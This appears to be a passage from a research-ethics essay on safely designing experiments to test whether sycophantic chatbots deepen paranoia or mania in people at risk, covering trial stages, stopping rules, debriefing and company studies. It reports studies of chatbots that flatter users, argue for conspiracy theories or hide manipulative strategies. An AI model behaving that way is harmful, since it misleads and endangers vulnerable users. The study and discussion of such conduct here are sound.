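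Some commissioners were not convinced. Eric Cassell, a physician, objected that Rosenstein had spoken as if the symptoms would certainly be short and mild. Rosenstein replied that this was true in the overwhelming majority of cases, and Cassell answered, "Probability means that sometimes it's not the case." Alexander Capron, a law professor, asked whether researchers had followed up participants for long enough to know about lasting harm, since finding no evidence of it means nothing if nobody has looked. Rosenstein conceded that he didn't think they had done so consistently. Alta Charo, another law professor, said this research was different because the researchers intend the harm, while most studies only risk it.

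The most relevant of these studies used ketamine, an anaesthetic that causes brief psychosis-like symptoms at low doses. Beck, Hindley and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of ketamine on psychopathology and implications for understanding schizophrenia*, combined 36 studies of 725 healthy volunteers and found that ketamine raised symptom scores by about one and a half standard deviations. They found too few studies of people with schizophrenia to combine.

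Lahti, Warfel and colleagues (2001) looked for lasting harm in *Long-Term Outcome of Patients Who Receive Ketamine during Research*. They reviewed about 90 infusions of ketamine given to 30 patients with schizophrenia at a research hospital in Maryland. Twenty minutes after a typical dose, symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations were 30% worse than with a placebo, but they returned to their usual level by 90 minutes. None of the patients had a serious reaction, though at least three declined further infusions, two of them because they had disliked the experience. Two patients reported more delusions during the following day, which eased within 48 hours without treatment.

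To look for longer-term effects, the researchers matched 25 of these patients with 25 who had taken part in other studies at the same hospital. After an average of eight months, they found no significant difference in symptoms, incidents on the ward or medication. The ketamine group's average symptom score was slightly lower. This is fairly good evidence that ketamine did no lasting harm to the typical patient. But the study was retrospective, and the raters were not blind to who had received ketamine. All of the comparison patients and 22 of the 25 in the ketamine group had spent time off their medication for research, so the study can't show whether taking part in research did harm overall. A comparison of averages could also miss one patient in 25 who did badly, and Lahti and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to rule out negative effects.

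William Carpenter, who directed the Maryland centre, had already defended the studies in 1999. According to Lahti and colleagues, he collected data from three North American institutions and found that symptoms usually lasted less than an hour and never more than two hours, and that patients generally did not find them distressing. Both defences came from the centre that ran some of the experiments. David Cox, a geneticist on the commission, had warned at the 1998 hearing that researchers in a field easily convince one another that their work is good science. He wanted people with no stake in the research to judge its design.

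### Inducing paranoia without drugs

Psychologists also induce paranoid thoughts by ordinary means. A common one is Cyberball, a computer game of catch in which the other players stop throwing the participant the ball. *Experimental studies of paranoid thinking in clinical and nonclinical populations* (Ellett, Varese and colleagues, 2023) combined 30 studies with 3,898 participants and found a medium effect on paranoia, about half a standard deviation. Only one study used patients alone, three compared patients with other people, and the other 26 included no patients.

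Ellett and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether healthy volunteers can stand in for people at risk. In one study, making people anxious raised paranoia more in those who were prone to psychosis. In another, social exclusion had much the same effect whether or not people were prone to psychosis. Nobody knows which pattern the effects of using a chatbot would follow.

*A randomised controlled test in virtual reality* (Wei, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) recruited people with raised paranoia. The researchers advertised on social media in Oxfordshire, and 1,581 people filled in a questionnaire about paranoid thoughts. Of these, 296 scored high enough to take part and 122 did. The researchers excluded people with epilepsy triggered by flashing lights and people who could not use the headset, but they did not exclude people for having a psychiatric diagnosis. Each participant spent three minutes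 in a virtual lift with five computer-generated passengers and then rated how hostile the passengers seemed. The average rating was 285 out of 600 when the passengers' neutral faces were still and 145 when they moved. The session took about 45 minutes and ended with a debriefing.

A chatbot study could copy two features of this experiment. The passengers did nothing hostile, so any threat came from the participant's own interpretation, and the researchers didn't have to frighten anyone. The researchers also learned something by comparing two fairly ordinary versions of the same scene. A chatbot study could likewise test whether agreeableness matters by comparing an ordinary chatbot with a slightly less agreeable one, without building a dangerous one.

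### Where a conversation differs from a drug

The symptoms ketamine causes last about an hour because the body clears the drug, so researchers can wait for them to pass before sending a patient back to the ward. But a conversation with a chatbot leaves the participant with reasons for a belief, and those reasons may seem just as good the next morning. Researchers have no equivalent of an antidote, because the participant may not accept their explanation that the chatbot had been set up to agree.

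The dose is also hard to define. Lahti's patients received between 0.1 and 0.5 milligrams of ketamine per kilogram of body weight, a dose other researchers can repeat, but twenty minutes with a chatbot is a different dose for each participant. A company can also update its model halfway through a study, so that the last 30 participants talk to a different chatbot from the first 30.

Participants can also continue at home with their own chatbot, which Lahti's patients could not do with ketamine. The participants' exposure then continues without a clinician, possibly late at night, with a chatbot that may retain everything else they have told it.

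Chatbot experiments would also differ from ketamine studies in purpose. Rosenstein told the commission that merely showing that researchers can make someone psychotic has little value, and that the value lies in linking symptoms to what happens in the brain. A chatbot experiment would mainly show whether the exposure does harm, much like experiments in which people with asthma breathe low levels of air pollution. That can be a good reason for a study when hundreds of millions of people already have the exposure. But given the difference in purpose, a board can't approve the experiment simply because ketamine studies went well. Experiments that induce paranoia are a better guide because they also work through how people interpret an experience, although three minutes in a virtual lift is much less personal than a conversation.

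### A design that a board could approve

Suppose a team wants to know whether an agreeable chatbot strengthens an unfounded suspicion more than a neutral one does in people at risk. At least in the first study, participants should discuss an invented story instead of their own fears. They could read about an office worker whose colleagues go quiet when she enters the room, and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the colleagues are plotting against her. They would then discuss the story with a chatbot and rate the likelihood again. An invented story will probably affect people less than events in their own lives would, but the team should accept that loss of realism until it knows how people react.

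The first at-risk participants should be adults who have had an episode of psychosis or mania, have been well for at least six months, and have a clinician who knows they are taking part. They should already use a chatbot, so that the study doesn't introduce them to one, and they must have the capacity to decide whether to join this particular study. Rosenstein would exclude people with a strong history of suicide attempts or violence from high-risk studies unless there were compelling reasons and extra protection. A chatbot study should do the same, and should at first also exclude anyone whose earlier delusions involved a chatbot.

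Setting off someone's first episode may do the most damage, so starting with people who score high on a questionnaire but have never been ill may not be safer than starting with people who have been ill. Another psychiatrist, Shore, said at the 1998 hearing that the longer a first psychosis goes untreated, the worse the long-term outcome, whereas in people with chronic schizophrenia it seemed to make no difference five years later whether they had had a fourth or a sixth episode. People who have been ill before may relapse more easily, but they also know their warning signs and have someone to call. However, starting with them would at first leave out people close to a first episode, the stage that stood out in the Vanderbilt records.

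Researchers should use a model that runs on their own computers, so that no company can change it during the study, and switch off any memory between sessions. They should also restrict what it can write. In a safe experiment, participants would type freely and the chatbot would choose from several hundred replies that clinicians have approved. This reverses the design of psychosis-bench, in which the user follows a script and the chatbot replies freely. None of the approved replies would claim that the chatbot is conscious, tell the participant that they are special, or advise against medication or seeing other people. The conversations would be stiffer than real ones, but every participant would face the same limited risk. The team can test the replies on simulated users thousands of times before a person sees any of them.

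Rosenstein wanted researchers to use a challenge strong enough to measure but no stronger. In a chatbot study, they should find the mildest level of chatbot agreement that shifts healthy volunteers' ratings and start there. Three sessions a week apart, each with about 15 minutes of conversation, would be enough. Sessions should take place in the morning, and anyone who has slept badly for the past two nights should come back another day. A clinician should follow the conversation on a second screen and be able to interrupt. The team should ask participants not to discuss the story with their own chatbot that week, and ask afterwards whether they did.

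Each participant also needs a stopping rule. The clinician should end the session if the participant starts to apply the story to their own life, becomes agitated or unusually elated, or gives a rating more than 30 points higher than before. The participant should not go home until the rating has come back down or somebody has agreed on a plan with the participant's usual clinician. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but the team has to choose it in advance, because a researcher hoping for a strong result may be reluctant to end a session.

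An independent monitoring committee should decide whether to stop the whole study. A small committee could include a psychiatrist, a statistician and someone who has had psychosis, none of whom are colleagues of the researchers. The committee should see the results for each chatbot separately, while the researchers remain blind to them. It should count every hospital admission, suicide attempt and relapse during the study, whether or not the researchers think the chatbot caused it. Otherwise the researchers could dismiss each relapse as the result of a bad week.

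The board should also ask what the team will do with each possible result. If 15 minutes of conversation caused a lasting rise in people's conviction, that would be an important warning. If conviction didn't change, the finding would be only weakly reassuring, because the sessions are much shorter than the use that worries clinicians. The study is therefore most informative if some participants get slightly worse, and the team should tell them this before they agree to take part.

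### How little a small study can rule out

A study can record no serious events even if its sessions carry a fair amount of risk. If the sessions cause a serious event in a share p of participants, the chance that none of n participants has one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 60 participants the upper bound is 5%, so the study rules out only rates above one in 20.

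Lahti and colleagues' 30 patients give an upper bound of about 10% on the risk of a serious event. The 90 infusions those patients received without a serious event are weaker evidence than 90 separate patients would be, because someone who tolerates one infusion will probably tolerate the next. A small experiment is almost useless for studying a much rarer harm. To rule out a harm at the rate OpenAI estimates, seven in 10,000, researchers would need about 4,300 participants and no events.

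The sample size depends on the effect the team hopes to detect. If an agreeable chatbot raised suspicion by half a standard deviation, the average in Ellett and colleagues' analysis, the team would need roughly 60 people in each group for a good chance of detecting it. About 120 people at risk would therefore take part, and half of them would talk to the agreeable chatbot. They should join in stages, with the monitoring committee reviewing at least a month of follow-up before each new stage.

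| Stage | New participants | People at risk who have used the agreeable chatbot so far | Upper bound if none has had a serious event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 40 | 0 | No information |
| First group at risk | 20 | 10 | 26% |
| Second group at risk | 40 | 30 | 10% |
| Third group at risk | 60 | 60 | 5% |

Some participants will relapse during any study, so the committee can't stop it at the first event. Suppose that 2% of participants would have a serious event during the study period even without the chatbot. If the committee pauses the study when two of the first 20 participants have one, there is a 6% chance that it will pause even if the chatbot adds no risk. If the true rate were 15%, the committee would pause the study 82% of the time under the same rule. The rule would miss many smaller increases, so the later stages need their own rules. A pause should lead to a review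 of both cases, and the committee can let the study continue if neither was related to it.

### Trials that reduce exposure

Researchers can also study whether chatbots cause harm by reducing people's exposure to them. They could recruit people at risk who already use a chatbot for several hours a day and randomly assign half of them to a limit, such as 30 minutes a day and nothing after ten at night, or to a less agreeable chatbot. The rest would carry on as before. If the group whose use changed slept better, held their unusual beliefs less firmly or relapsed less often, that would be evidence that their earlier chatbot use had been making things worse. Nobody would spend more time with a chatbot because of the study, and some participants might benefit.

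A trial like this also answers whether it helps to tell patients not to use a chatbot. Clinicians already face this question (Shah and Morrin's patient had "no ChatGPT" in his care plan), and nobody knows the answer. Simulated users can help researchers choose the alternative chatbot. In SIM-VAIL, one better reply early on made the rest of a conversation safer, so a modest change might be enough, and a trial could test whether real users benefit from it.

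Reducing exposure has risks too. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company may feel lonelier without it, and a few people may be worse off. Participants may also break the restriction, or switch to another chatbot that the researchers can't see. It isn't clear how many would tolerate a less agreeable chatbot. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* were more eager to return to the sycophantic version, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed their more sycophantic version less. The comparison group continues its heavy use while researchers watch, so the team needs a plan for helping anyone in that group who gets worse.

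These trials also have to be large. If 20% of participants would relapse within six months and limiting chatbot use cut that to 10%, a trial would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because a chatbot might help start a delusion that then continues even after the chatbot is taken away. Even so, boards should generally want to see a trial that reduces exposure, or a good explanation of why one wouldn't work, before they approve a study that increases it.

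### Leaving people at risk out

The simplest policy is to exclude people at risk from every chatbot experiment. The argument for it is that these participants stand to gain nothing themselves, a relapse can end a job or a marriage, and nobody can yet tell them how likely a relapse is. Evidence from chat logs and simulated users already justifies making chatbots less sycophantic, so companies don't need to wait for an experiment on patients to do that.

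But excluding people at risk also does harm, mostly to them. They use chatbots anyway, and without trials nobody will know which safeguards work for them. A safeguard that helps the average user could even make them worse. For example, if a chatbot suddenly begins to contradict a paranoid user, the user might decide it is part of the plot. Researchers who study ketamine can learn a lot from healthy volunteers, because the drug produces symptoms in them too. But a chatbot experiment on healthy volunteers could find no harm and give the false impression that the product is safe.

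Rhetaugh Dumas, another member of the commission, asked in 1998 why the prospect of provoking symptoms troubled her colleagues more when the participants were psychiatric patients, even ones who could consent. She said that many studies have unknown long-term effects and that people with other illnesses may join them. Part of the reason for the extra concern is that a chatbot experiment could impair the judgement a participant needs to withdraw. That risk justifies strict stopping rules and having a clinician watch, but not excluding everyone who has ever had an episode. A sensible policy would exclude people for their current condition, such as active symptoms or a week of poor sleep, rather than for a diagnosis from years ago.

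Boards could also ask researchers who already run experiments on the general public to include a question about past psychosis or mania at sign-up, check on anyone who says yes a few days later, and report those participants' results separately. Some people won't disclose an episode, but most of these studies currently provide no information about people who have had one. If one participant in 50 answered yes, ten experiments of 1,500 people each would include 300 people who had been ill before. If half of them talked to the chatbot under test and none came to serious harm, the upper bound on that risk would be 2%, compared with 5% from the staged trial, although the conversations would be much shorter and milder.

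## Debriefing and follow-up

Someone who finishes an experiment with an agreeable chatbot may go home with a belief the researchers helped create. In a debriefing afterwards, which is sometimes a talk but more often a page of text, researchers explain what the study did and why, disclose what they held back, and try to correct false beliefs and relieve distress. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* uses the word "dehoaxing" for convincing people that the researchers really did deceive them. Simply telling them may not be enough. A student given a false test score, for example, may need a demonstration that the researchers made it up.

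A full explanation can also hurt participants. In recommendations published by HHS, a federal advisory committee expected many students rejected on a simulated dating app to find the debriefing itself humiliating.

### What the rules require

The Common Rule contains no general duty to debrief. The closest provision in HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) applies when consent is waived or altered, and requires that participants get "additional pertinent information after participation" whenever appropriate. Researchers running an exempt experiment may mislead participants about its purpose only if the participants agree to this in advance, but the exemption doesn't require researchers to tell them the truth later. The advisory committee said only that researchers should "consider debriefing". An exempt study of a flattering chatbot can therefore lawfully end without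 a debriefing.

The American Psychological Association's code, which Oregon State University quotes, is stricter. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception as early as they can, no later than the end of data collection, and let people withdraw their data. They must take reasonable steps to correct misconceptions they know about. If they have a scientific or humane reason to delay or withhold the explanation, they must reduce the risk of harm. The 1982 version in Athabasca University's *Principle H* gave researchers who withhold the explanation "a special responsibility to monitor the research". The code binds only psychologists, so a review board has to impose the same terms on a team of computer scientists.

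The code's final deadline is too late for people at risk. A study that recruits for a year could leave its first participant misinformed for most of that time. Researchers delay debriefing because participants may tell one another about the study, a legitimate concern when many of them come from one support group. But Oregon State University advises shorter delays for riskier studies, and says some may need to debrief participants immediately and in person, even if that makes later recruitment harder.

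US rules also limit how far researchers can deceive people at risk. A board can let researchers leave required information, such as the study's purpose, out of the consent form only if the study meets the same minimal-risk condition that applies to waiving consent. A study in which people with a past psychotic episode talk to a chatbot built to agree with them probably doesn't meet that condition, so researchers would have to tell participants about the chatbot beforehand. They can still withhold which version each participant is using, as drug trials do with placebos, provided participants know that there are two.

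### Beliefs that outlast the correction

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, found that people can keep a belief after learning that its basis was invented. They ran experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. According to a later paper by Anderson, Lepper and Ross, the task was to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told each student that she had done well or badly, a result they had assigned at random in advance. After they explained this, the false result still tended to influence how the students judged their own ability. It also tended to influence how observers judged the students' ability, though the observers had watched the whole session, including the debriefing.

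The students probably thought of reasons for their result, such as having always been good at reading people, and kept believing those reasons after the result was withdrawn. An agreeable chatbot supplies many such reasons. Ross and colleagues also tried a "process" debriefing, in which they explained to the students how first impressions survive correction. This generally removed the students' false views of themselves. A newer experiment used a page and a half of invented evidence that risk-taking makes people better firefighters. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports success with training people to recognize the bias and with counter-speech (arguing against the retracted claim).

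A standard debriefing may do very little. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) showed people false claims about COVID-19 and measured their vaccine hesitancy. Hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher than among people who had read neutral material, or 8.4 points higher if participants read a standard debriefing before answering. That reduction was not statistically significant, so the debriefing may have had no effect. Standard debriefings worked better on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

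Clayton and colleagues then wrote a more effective debriefing. Immediately after answering, participants read a detailed fact-check and ticked a box to confirm that they had been shown false information for research. In two experiments with 4,772 people, this raised the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. Some participants may only have given the answer the researchers obviously wanted, and Clayton and colleagues leave open whether the change was sincere or lasting.

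Two other studies did check whether the effects of debriefing lasted. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up with 1,547 people a week after showing them invented news stories about COVID-19 and correcting each one. The rate of false memories had fallen from 12% to 7.25%, and the average rating of the stories' truth from 29 to 21 out of 100. But 21.6% still believed the most convincing story, about a contact-tracing app, even after a second debriefing. Only 1,738 of the original 4,228 participants had completed the follow-up, and there was no undebriefed group because Greene and Murphy didn't want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers led 52% of participants to believe in an event that had never happened. The rate fell to 6.8% right after the debriefing and was 8% three days later.

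*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to one of a sycophantic chatbot. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and some of them talked to a version of GPT-4o that argued for it. Their belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then told them that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted each of its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results. This is encouraging, but participants gave all their ratings in one sitting and had started out unsure.

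A debriefing also may not fully replace help in spotting manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes an AI adviser's manipulative tactics. The debriefing lowered ratings of the advice's accuracy by 0.98 points among the 250 people who had not used the interface and by 0.61 points among the 238 who had. Afterwards, people who had not used the interface still rated the advice as more accurate and intended to rely on it more, by a little over 0.4 standard deviations on both measures.

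Researchers seem to do best when they correct specific claims promptly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received the correct answer after each of five conversations with a chatbot, an explanation of the deception at the end, and an experimenter's email address in case of concerns. Providing an email address is reasonable for a quiz, but someone who is becoming delusional is unlikely to email the experimenter about it.

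### When the explanation confirms the suspicion

Suppose a woman who once believed that her colleagues were spying on her takes part in a chatbot experiment. Afterwards, a researcher truthfully explains that the team built the chatbot to agree with her, wrote its replies in advance and had a clinician read the conversation on another screen. This explanation could convince her that people are watching and manipulating her. If the researcher says nothing, she keeps whatever suspicion the chatbot encouraged, and she may later learn from the published paper that the team hid something from her.

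The best approach is to leave almost nothing to reveal at the debriefing. Before the session, the team can tell the participant that one version of the chatbot tends to agree with people, introduce the clinician and show her the second screen. Afterwards, they only need to tell her which version she used. The researcher can also show her the list of prepared replies and let her try the other version.

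Revealing the truth about a study in stages would be worse for a participant prone to suspicion than revealing it all at once, because each new disclosure could show that the last account was incomplete and leave the participant wondering what is still to come. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) revealed a chatbot's hidden strategies step by step during an interview, to hear what participants had assumed before they learned the truth. The researchers then explained everything and let participants withdraw their data or keep a copy.

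The subject of the conversation also affects whether researchers can correct false beliefs about it. Costello and colleagues could rebut a claim about chemtrails because the facts are public, but researchers do not know whether a participant's neighbours dislike her. If participants discuss the invented story about the office worker and her quiet colleagues, the researchers can write the ending and reveal at debriefing that the colleagues were planning a surprise party. This would correct a belief about the story, but not any suspicion the participant has begun to have about her own office.

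Debriefing can also make participants too suspicious. Greene and Murphy found that debriefed participants were less willing to believe fake stories they had not seen before, which they regard as a benefit. It probably is for most people, but a general lesson that sources deceive you could worsen paranoia in someone prone to it. The debriefer should therefore correct the chatbot's particular claims and avoid advising participants to be more suspicious. None of these experiments selected participants for their risk of psychosis, so how people at risk would react is a guess.

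A person should lead the debriefing, even though a second chatbot did this well for Costello and colleagues. A participant who already has strange ideas about AI shouldn't have to decide which of two chatbots to believe. The affirmation box that Clayton and colleagues used could also feel like pressure to sign a confession. Asking participants to explain in their own words what the chatbot was doing would show whether they understood, without requiring them to agree with a prepared sentence.

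If a participant remains convinced of a delusional belief, the debriefer shouldn't argue. Researchers can't rely on a debriefing to undo a delusion, so the clinician has to stop the session before a belief becomes that fixed. Oregon State University lets review boards waive debriefing when it would do more harm than the deception. For people at risk of psychosis or mania, this exception should justify at most a short delay until their own clinician can be present.

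### Warning people first

Telling participants beforehand that the chatbot may flatter or mislead them respects their choice, spares them an unpleasant surprise and may protect them, but it weakens the experiment. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of AI persuasion that used made-up statistics, warned participants only that chatbots sometimes invent things, because a fuller warning might have changed the results. It disclosed the strategy at the end and gave them a reading list.

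*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to shift their views. Some first read a short notice that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. The notice cut the shift in views by 48% and did not significantly lower trust in AI generally. Adding which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable further difference, so a team that has given a general warning may lose little by also being specific.

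The number of participants needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so halving the effect quadruples the number. The staged trial would need about 60 people per group to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, but about 250 to detect a quarter. If a warning halved both the effect and each person's risk, the study would do about twice as much harm in total, because it would need four times as many people. Researchers can recover some of the lost precision by having each participant discuss several stories.

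Teams should warn people at risk, because they can accept a danger only if they know about it. Results from warned participants are also useful, because if their suspicions still grow, an on-screen notice is not enough to protect users. The warning has to be about the conversation they are about to have, since Greene and Murphy's general posters about misinformation had no effect.

A team may also want to tell participants that the chatbot can't replace professional care. In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 768 students read about an imaginary chatbot. A statement that it could not replace professional care raised their awareness of its limits by about one standard deviation. The students didn't talk to the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether they would remember the warning an hour into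 a conversation.

### What people with schizophrenia said

Interviewers at three sites asked 28 research participants with schizophrenia for their views on recruitment, consent and debriefing. The participants strongly endorsed debriefing, and all 28 wanted to be told if researchers found a problem with their health. Twenty-six said they trusted the person who had told them about the study. Twenty-two had decided to join before they looked at the consent form, so researchers should give any warning about the chatbot aloud, in the first conversation.

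In a separate survey, 60 people with schizophrenia and 69 psychiatrists rated five safeguards: informed consent, alternative decision makers, ethics boards, safety monitoring boards and confidentiality. Both groups considered all five protective, with average scores between 3.54 and 4.07 out of 5. The interviews included only people who had agreed to take part in research. People who refuse may trust researchers less and want different protections.

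### Telling people that they scored high

Researchers who screen people for psychosis risk must decide whether to tell them the result. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, by Buck and Maheux, reports a survey of 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid volunteers. Participants answered a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they were. Of the 952 people in the analysis, 267 (28%) scored above the cutoff for elevated risk.

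High scorers were no more likely than others to have used a chatbot, but those who had used one relied on it more. Twenty-two percent used one several times a day, compared with 10% of low scorers, and 46% saw it as a therapist, compared with 22%. A quarter agreed that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions, compared with 6%. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that the questions may overlap, and someone who reports paranoid thoughts in one questionnaire will tend to report more in another. A single survey also can't show whether chatbot use raises the risk or being at risk leads people to use chatbots more.

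The university's ethics board ruled the survey exempt. Participants were anonymous to the researchers, and all received information about crisis support or finding mental health care, whatever they scored. This avoided singling anyone out, but a person with serious early symptoms got the same message as someone with none.

A high score on the questionnaire is weak evidence about any one person. Buck and Maheux point out that only a clinician can determine whether someone meets the criteria for high risk. Suppose that 3% of the 952 people, about 29, would meet them, and that the questionnaire identified 23 of those. The other 244 high scorers would not meet the criteria, so a message telling all 267 that they were at risk would be wrong for more than nine in ten of them. If 10% met the criteria and the questionnaire identified 76 of them, the message would still be wrong for about seven in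 ten.

The main argument for telling participants they may be at risk is that early treatment may improve the course of a first psychosis, and someone who has never discussed these experiences may not know that help exists. The 28 volunteers with schizophrenia also wanted to hear about health problems, although they already had a diagnosis and had less to fear from a new label. But a 19-year-old who reads that she may be at risk of psychosis could be frightened for months, hide it from an employer, or start to interpret ordinary odd thoughts as symptoms. Nearly half of the high scorers who used chatbots saw them as therapists, so many would probably turn to a chatbot as soon as they got the news.

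Researchers running an anonymous survey should not show people their scores. At the end, they can tell everyone which experiences are worth discussing with a doctor, such as hearing voices, frightening beliefs or a sudden drop in the ability to work or study. They can also offer a separate form for anyone who would like a clinic to call. If researchers know who the participants are, they should ask them beforehand whether they want to hear about a worrying result. A clinician should then phone the high scorers who said yes, interview them properly and tell them the interview's conclusion instead of their score.

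The Common Rule supports deciding this in advance, because consent forms should state, where appropriate, whether participants will learn clinically relevant results and under what conditions. But it also discourages disclosure by exempting researchers who reuse identifiable data under broad consent only if they do not plan to return individual results. A team that screens stored records for signs of psychosis should therefore seek full board review instead of using this exemption.

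An experiment that recruits people because they scored high for suspicious thoughts has to address why it chose them. Oregon State University advises that when students are chosen for a "negative" characteristic, for example, it might not be appropriate to explain the selection at the debriefing. That advice fits a personality trait better than a possible health problem. The team should tell people at recruitment that it is looking for those who report more suspicious thoughts than average, which is accurate and less alarming than "at risk of psychosis". People screened out for their symptoms should also be told where to get help, as Kim and colleagues arranged in the KAIST study.

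### A follow-up schedule

The schedule below suits an experiment in which people at risk talk to an agreeable chatbot. A survey needs much less.

| When | What the team does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first session | Agrees on a named clinician whom the participant and the team can both call, and asks which results and later news the participant wants | Judgement |
| Before the participant leaves each session | Talks for about 20 minutes, corrects the chatbot's particular claims, explains that beliefs can outlast a correction, and asks for a new belief rating | Evidence from the general public for the content; judgement that a person should deliver it face to face |
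| Two or three days later | Phones to ask about sleep, the belief, and whether the participant has discussed it with their own chatbot | Evidence that a few false beliefs remain after three days; judgement about sleep and chatbot use |
| Four weeks and three months later | Repeats the ratings and asks about sleep, relapse, medication and chatbot use | Judgement |
| After the study ends | Sends the results in plain language, and makes contact again if later findings or changes to the chatbot affect the participant | Judgement; the Common Rule covers only findings made during the study |

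The first phone call comes early because mania can build within a few sleepless nights. The few after-effects in the Maryland ketamine study also appeared within a day. Follow-up lasts three months as a compromise. Ms. A relapsed at about that point, but a longer follow-up would pick up more relapses unrelated to the study. The person who makes the later calls shouldn't know which chatbot the participant used, because expecting harm may make them more likely to find it.

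If each participant has one 20-minute debriefing and three 15-minute calls, 120 participants need about 130 hours of staff time, plus repeat attempts. Holding three sessions per participant, each with its own debriefing, would add 80 hours. A funded trial can afford this, and a team that can't should recruit fewer people.

Participants who don't answer a follow-up call may be in hospital or too suspicious to pick up the phone, so the team should not simply record them as missing data, as an ordinary survey might. After two or three attempts, the team should call the clinician or contact person, as the participant agreed at the start. The team should offer the same debriefing and follow-up calls to people who leave the study early. They should also be able to withdraw their conversations after learning what the study did, but the consent form should say that the team will keep an anonymous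 count of serious events, because withdrawals could otherwise remove people the study harmed from its results.

If the analysis shows that the agreeable chatbot made people with a past episode worse, the team should tell the participants who used it before they read it in the news. The team should also write to them if a company releases a product that behaves like that chatbot, or if the researchers find an error in what they said at the debriefing. An unexpected letter from a university about an AI experiment could unsettle participants, so they should choose in advance how they want to hear such news and whether it should go to their clinician first.

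## Studies by AI companies and covert field experiments

A company can usually make its chatbot more agreeable for hundreds of millions of people without anyone's permission, even though a university team needs an ethics board's approval to run a few chatbot sessions with 120 people at risk of psychosis or mania and must follow up with them for months.

### Whom the Common Rule binds

The Common Rule applies to federally funded research. Universities that take federal grants promise in writing to follow it in that research, and many have policies extending it to all research by their staff and students. In 2015 federal agencies proposed extending the rule to all clinical trials at institutions with federal research funding, but they dropped the idea from the final version. The Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds them. A firm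 that sold a chatbot as a treatment for depression could come under those rules, but a firm that sells a general-purpose assistant and studies its own users usually doesn't.

A company's study doesn't always fall under the Common Rule when a university is a partner. It depends on whether the university is "engaged" in the research, which normally means that its staff interact with participants or obtain identifiable private information about them. If a company runs an experiment alone and then shows a professor the results, the university may not need to review the study.

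States can close the gap. A Maryland law passed in 2002 requires anyone who does research on people to follow the federal rules, whoever funds it. In 2014 the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that the law already applied to experiments by internet companies.

### What companies have learned from conversations

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and measured how often such conversations occurred in real use. The team analysed a statistical sample, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI's account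 does not mention an ethics board or users' consent.

OpenAI acknowledges that its system raises false alarms, as any detector of rare emergencies does, but it doesn't publish an error rate. If 0.03% of users were in such an emergency, and the system caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the rest, it would flag about 0.07% of users, and two-thirds of those would be false alarms. The true figure could also be higher, because people may hide their symptoms or never type them. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That group is much larger than the group in an emergency, so the two figures don't conflict.

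In February, OpenAI promised new tests using simulated conversations in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), but gave no new estimate for psychosis or mania. In August, *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) still relied on OpenAI's 2025 estimate and noted that nobody outside the company had validated it.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier analysis by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. AI classifiers labelled more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence or the use of pet names, and no person read them. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months, keeping only the labels, which they linked to each user's internal account number. They surveyed 4,076 people through a pop-up. Most users rarely showed signs of emotional attachment,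 but the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

The survey was voluntary, but Phang and colleagues describe automation, rather than consent, as the protection for people whose conversations they classified. Automation protects users from embarrassment, but it doesn't help a user whose labels show him getting worse, because the researchers designed the system so that nobody would look at his conversations.

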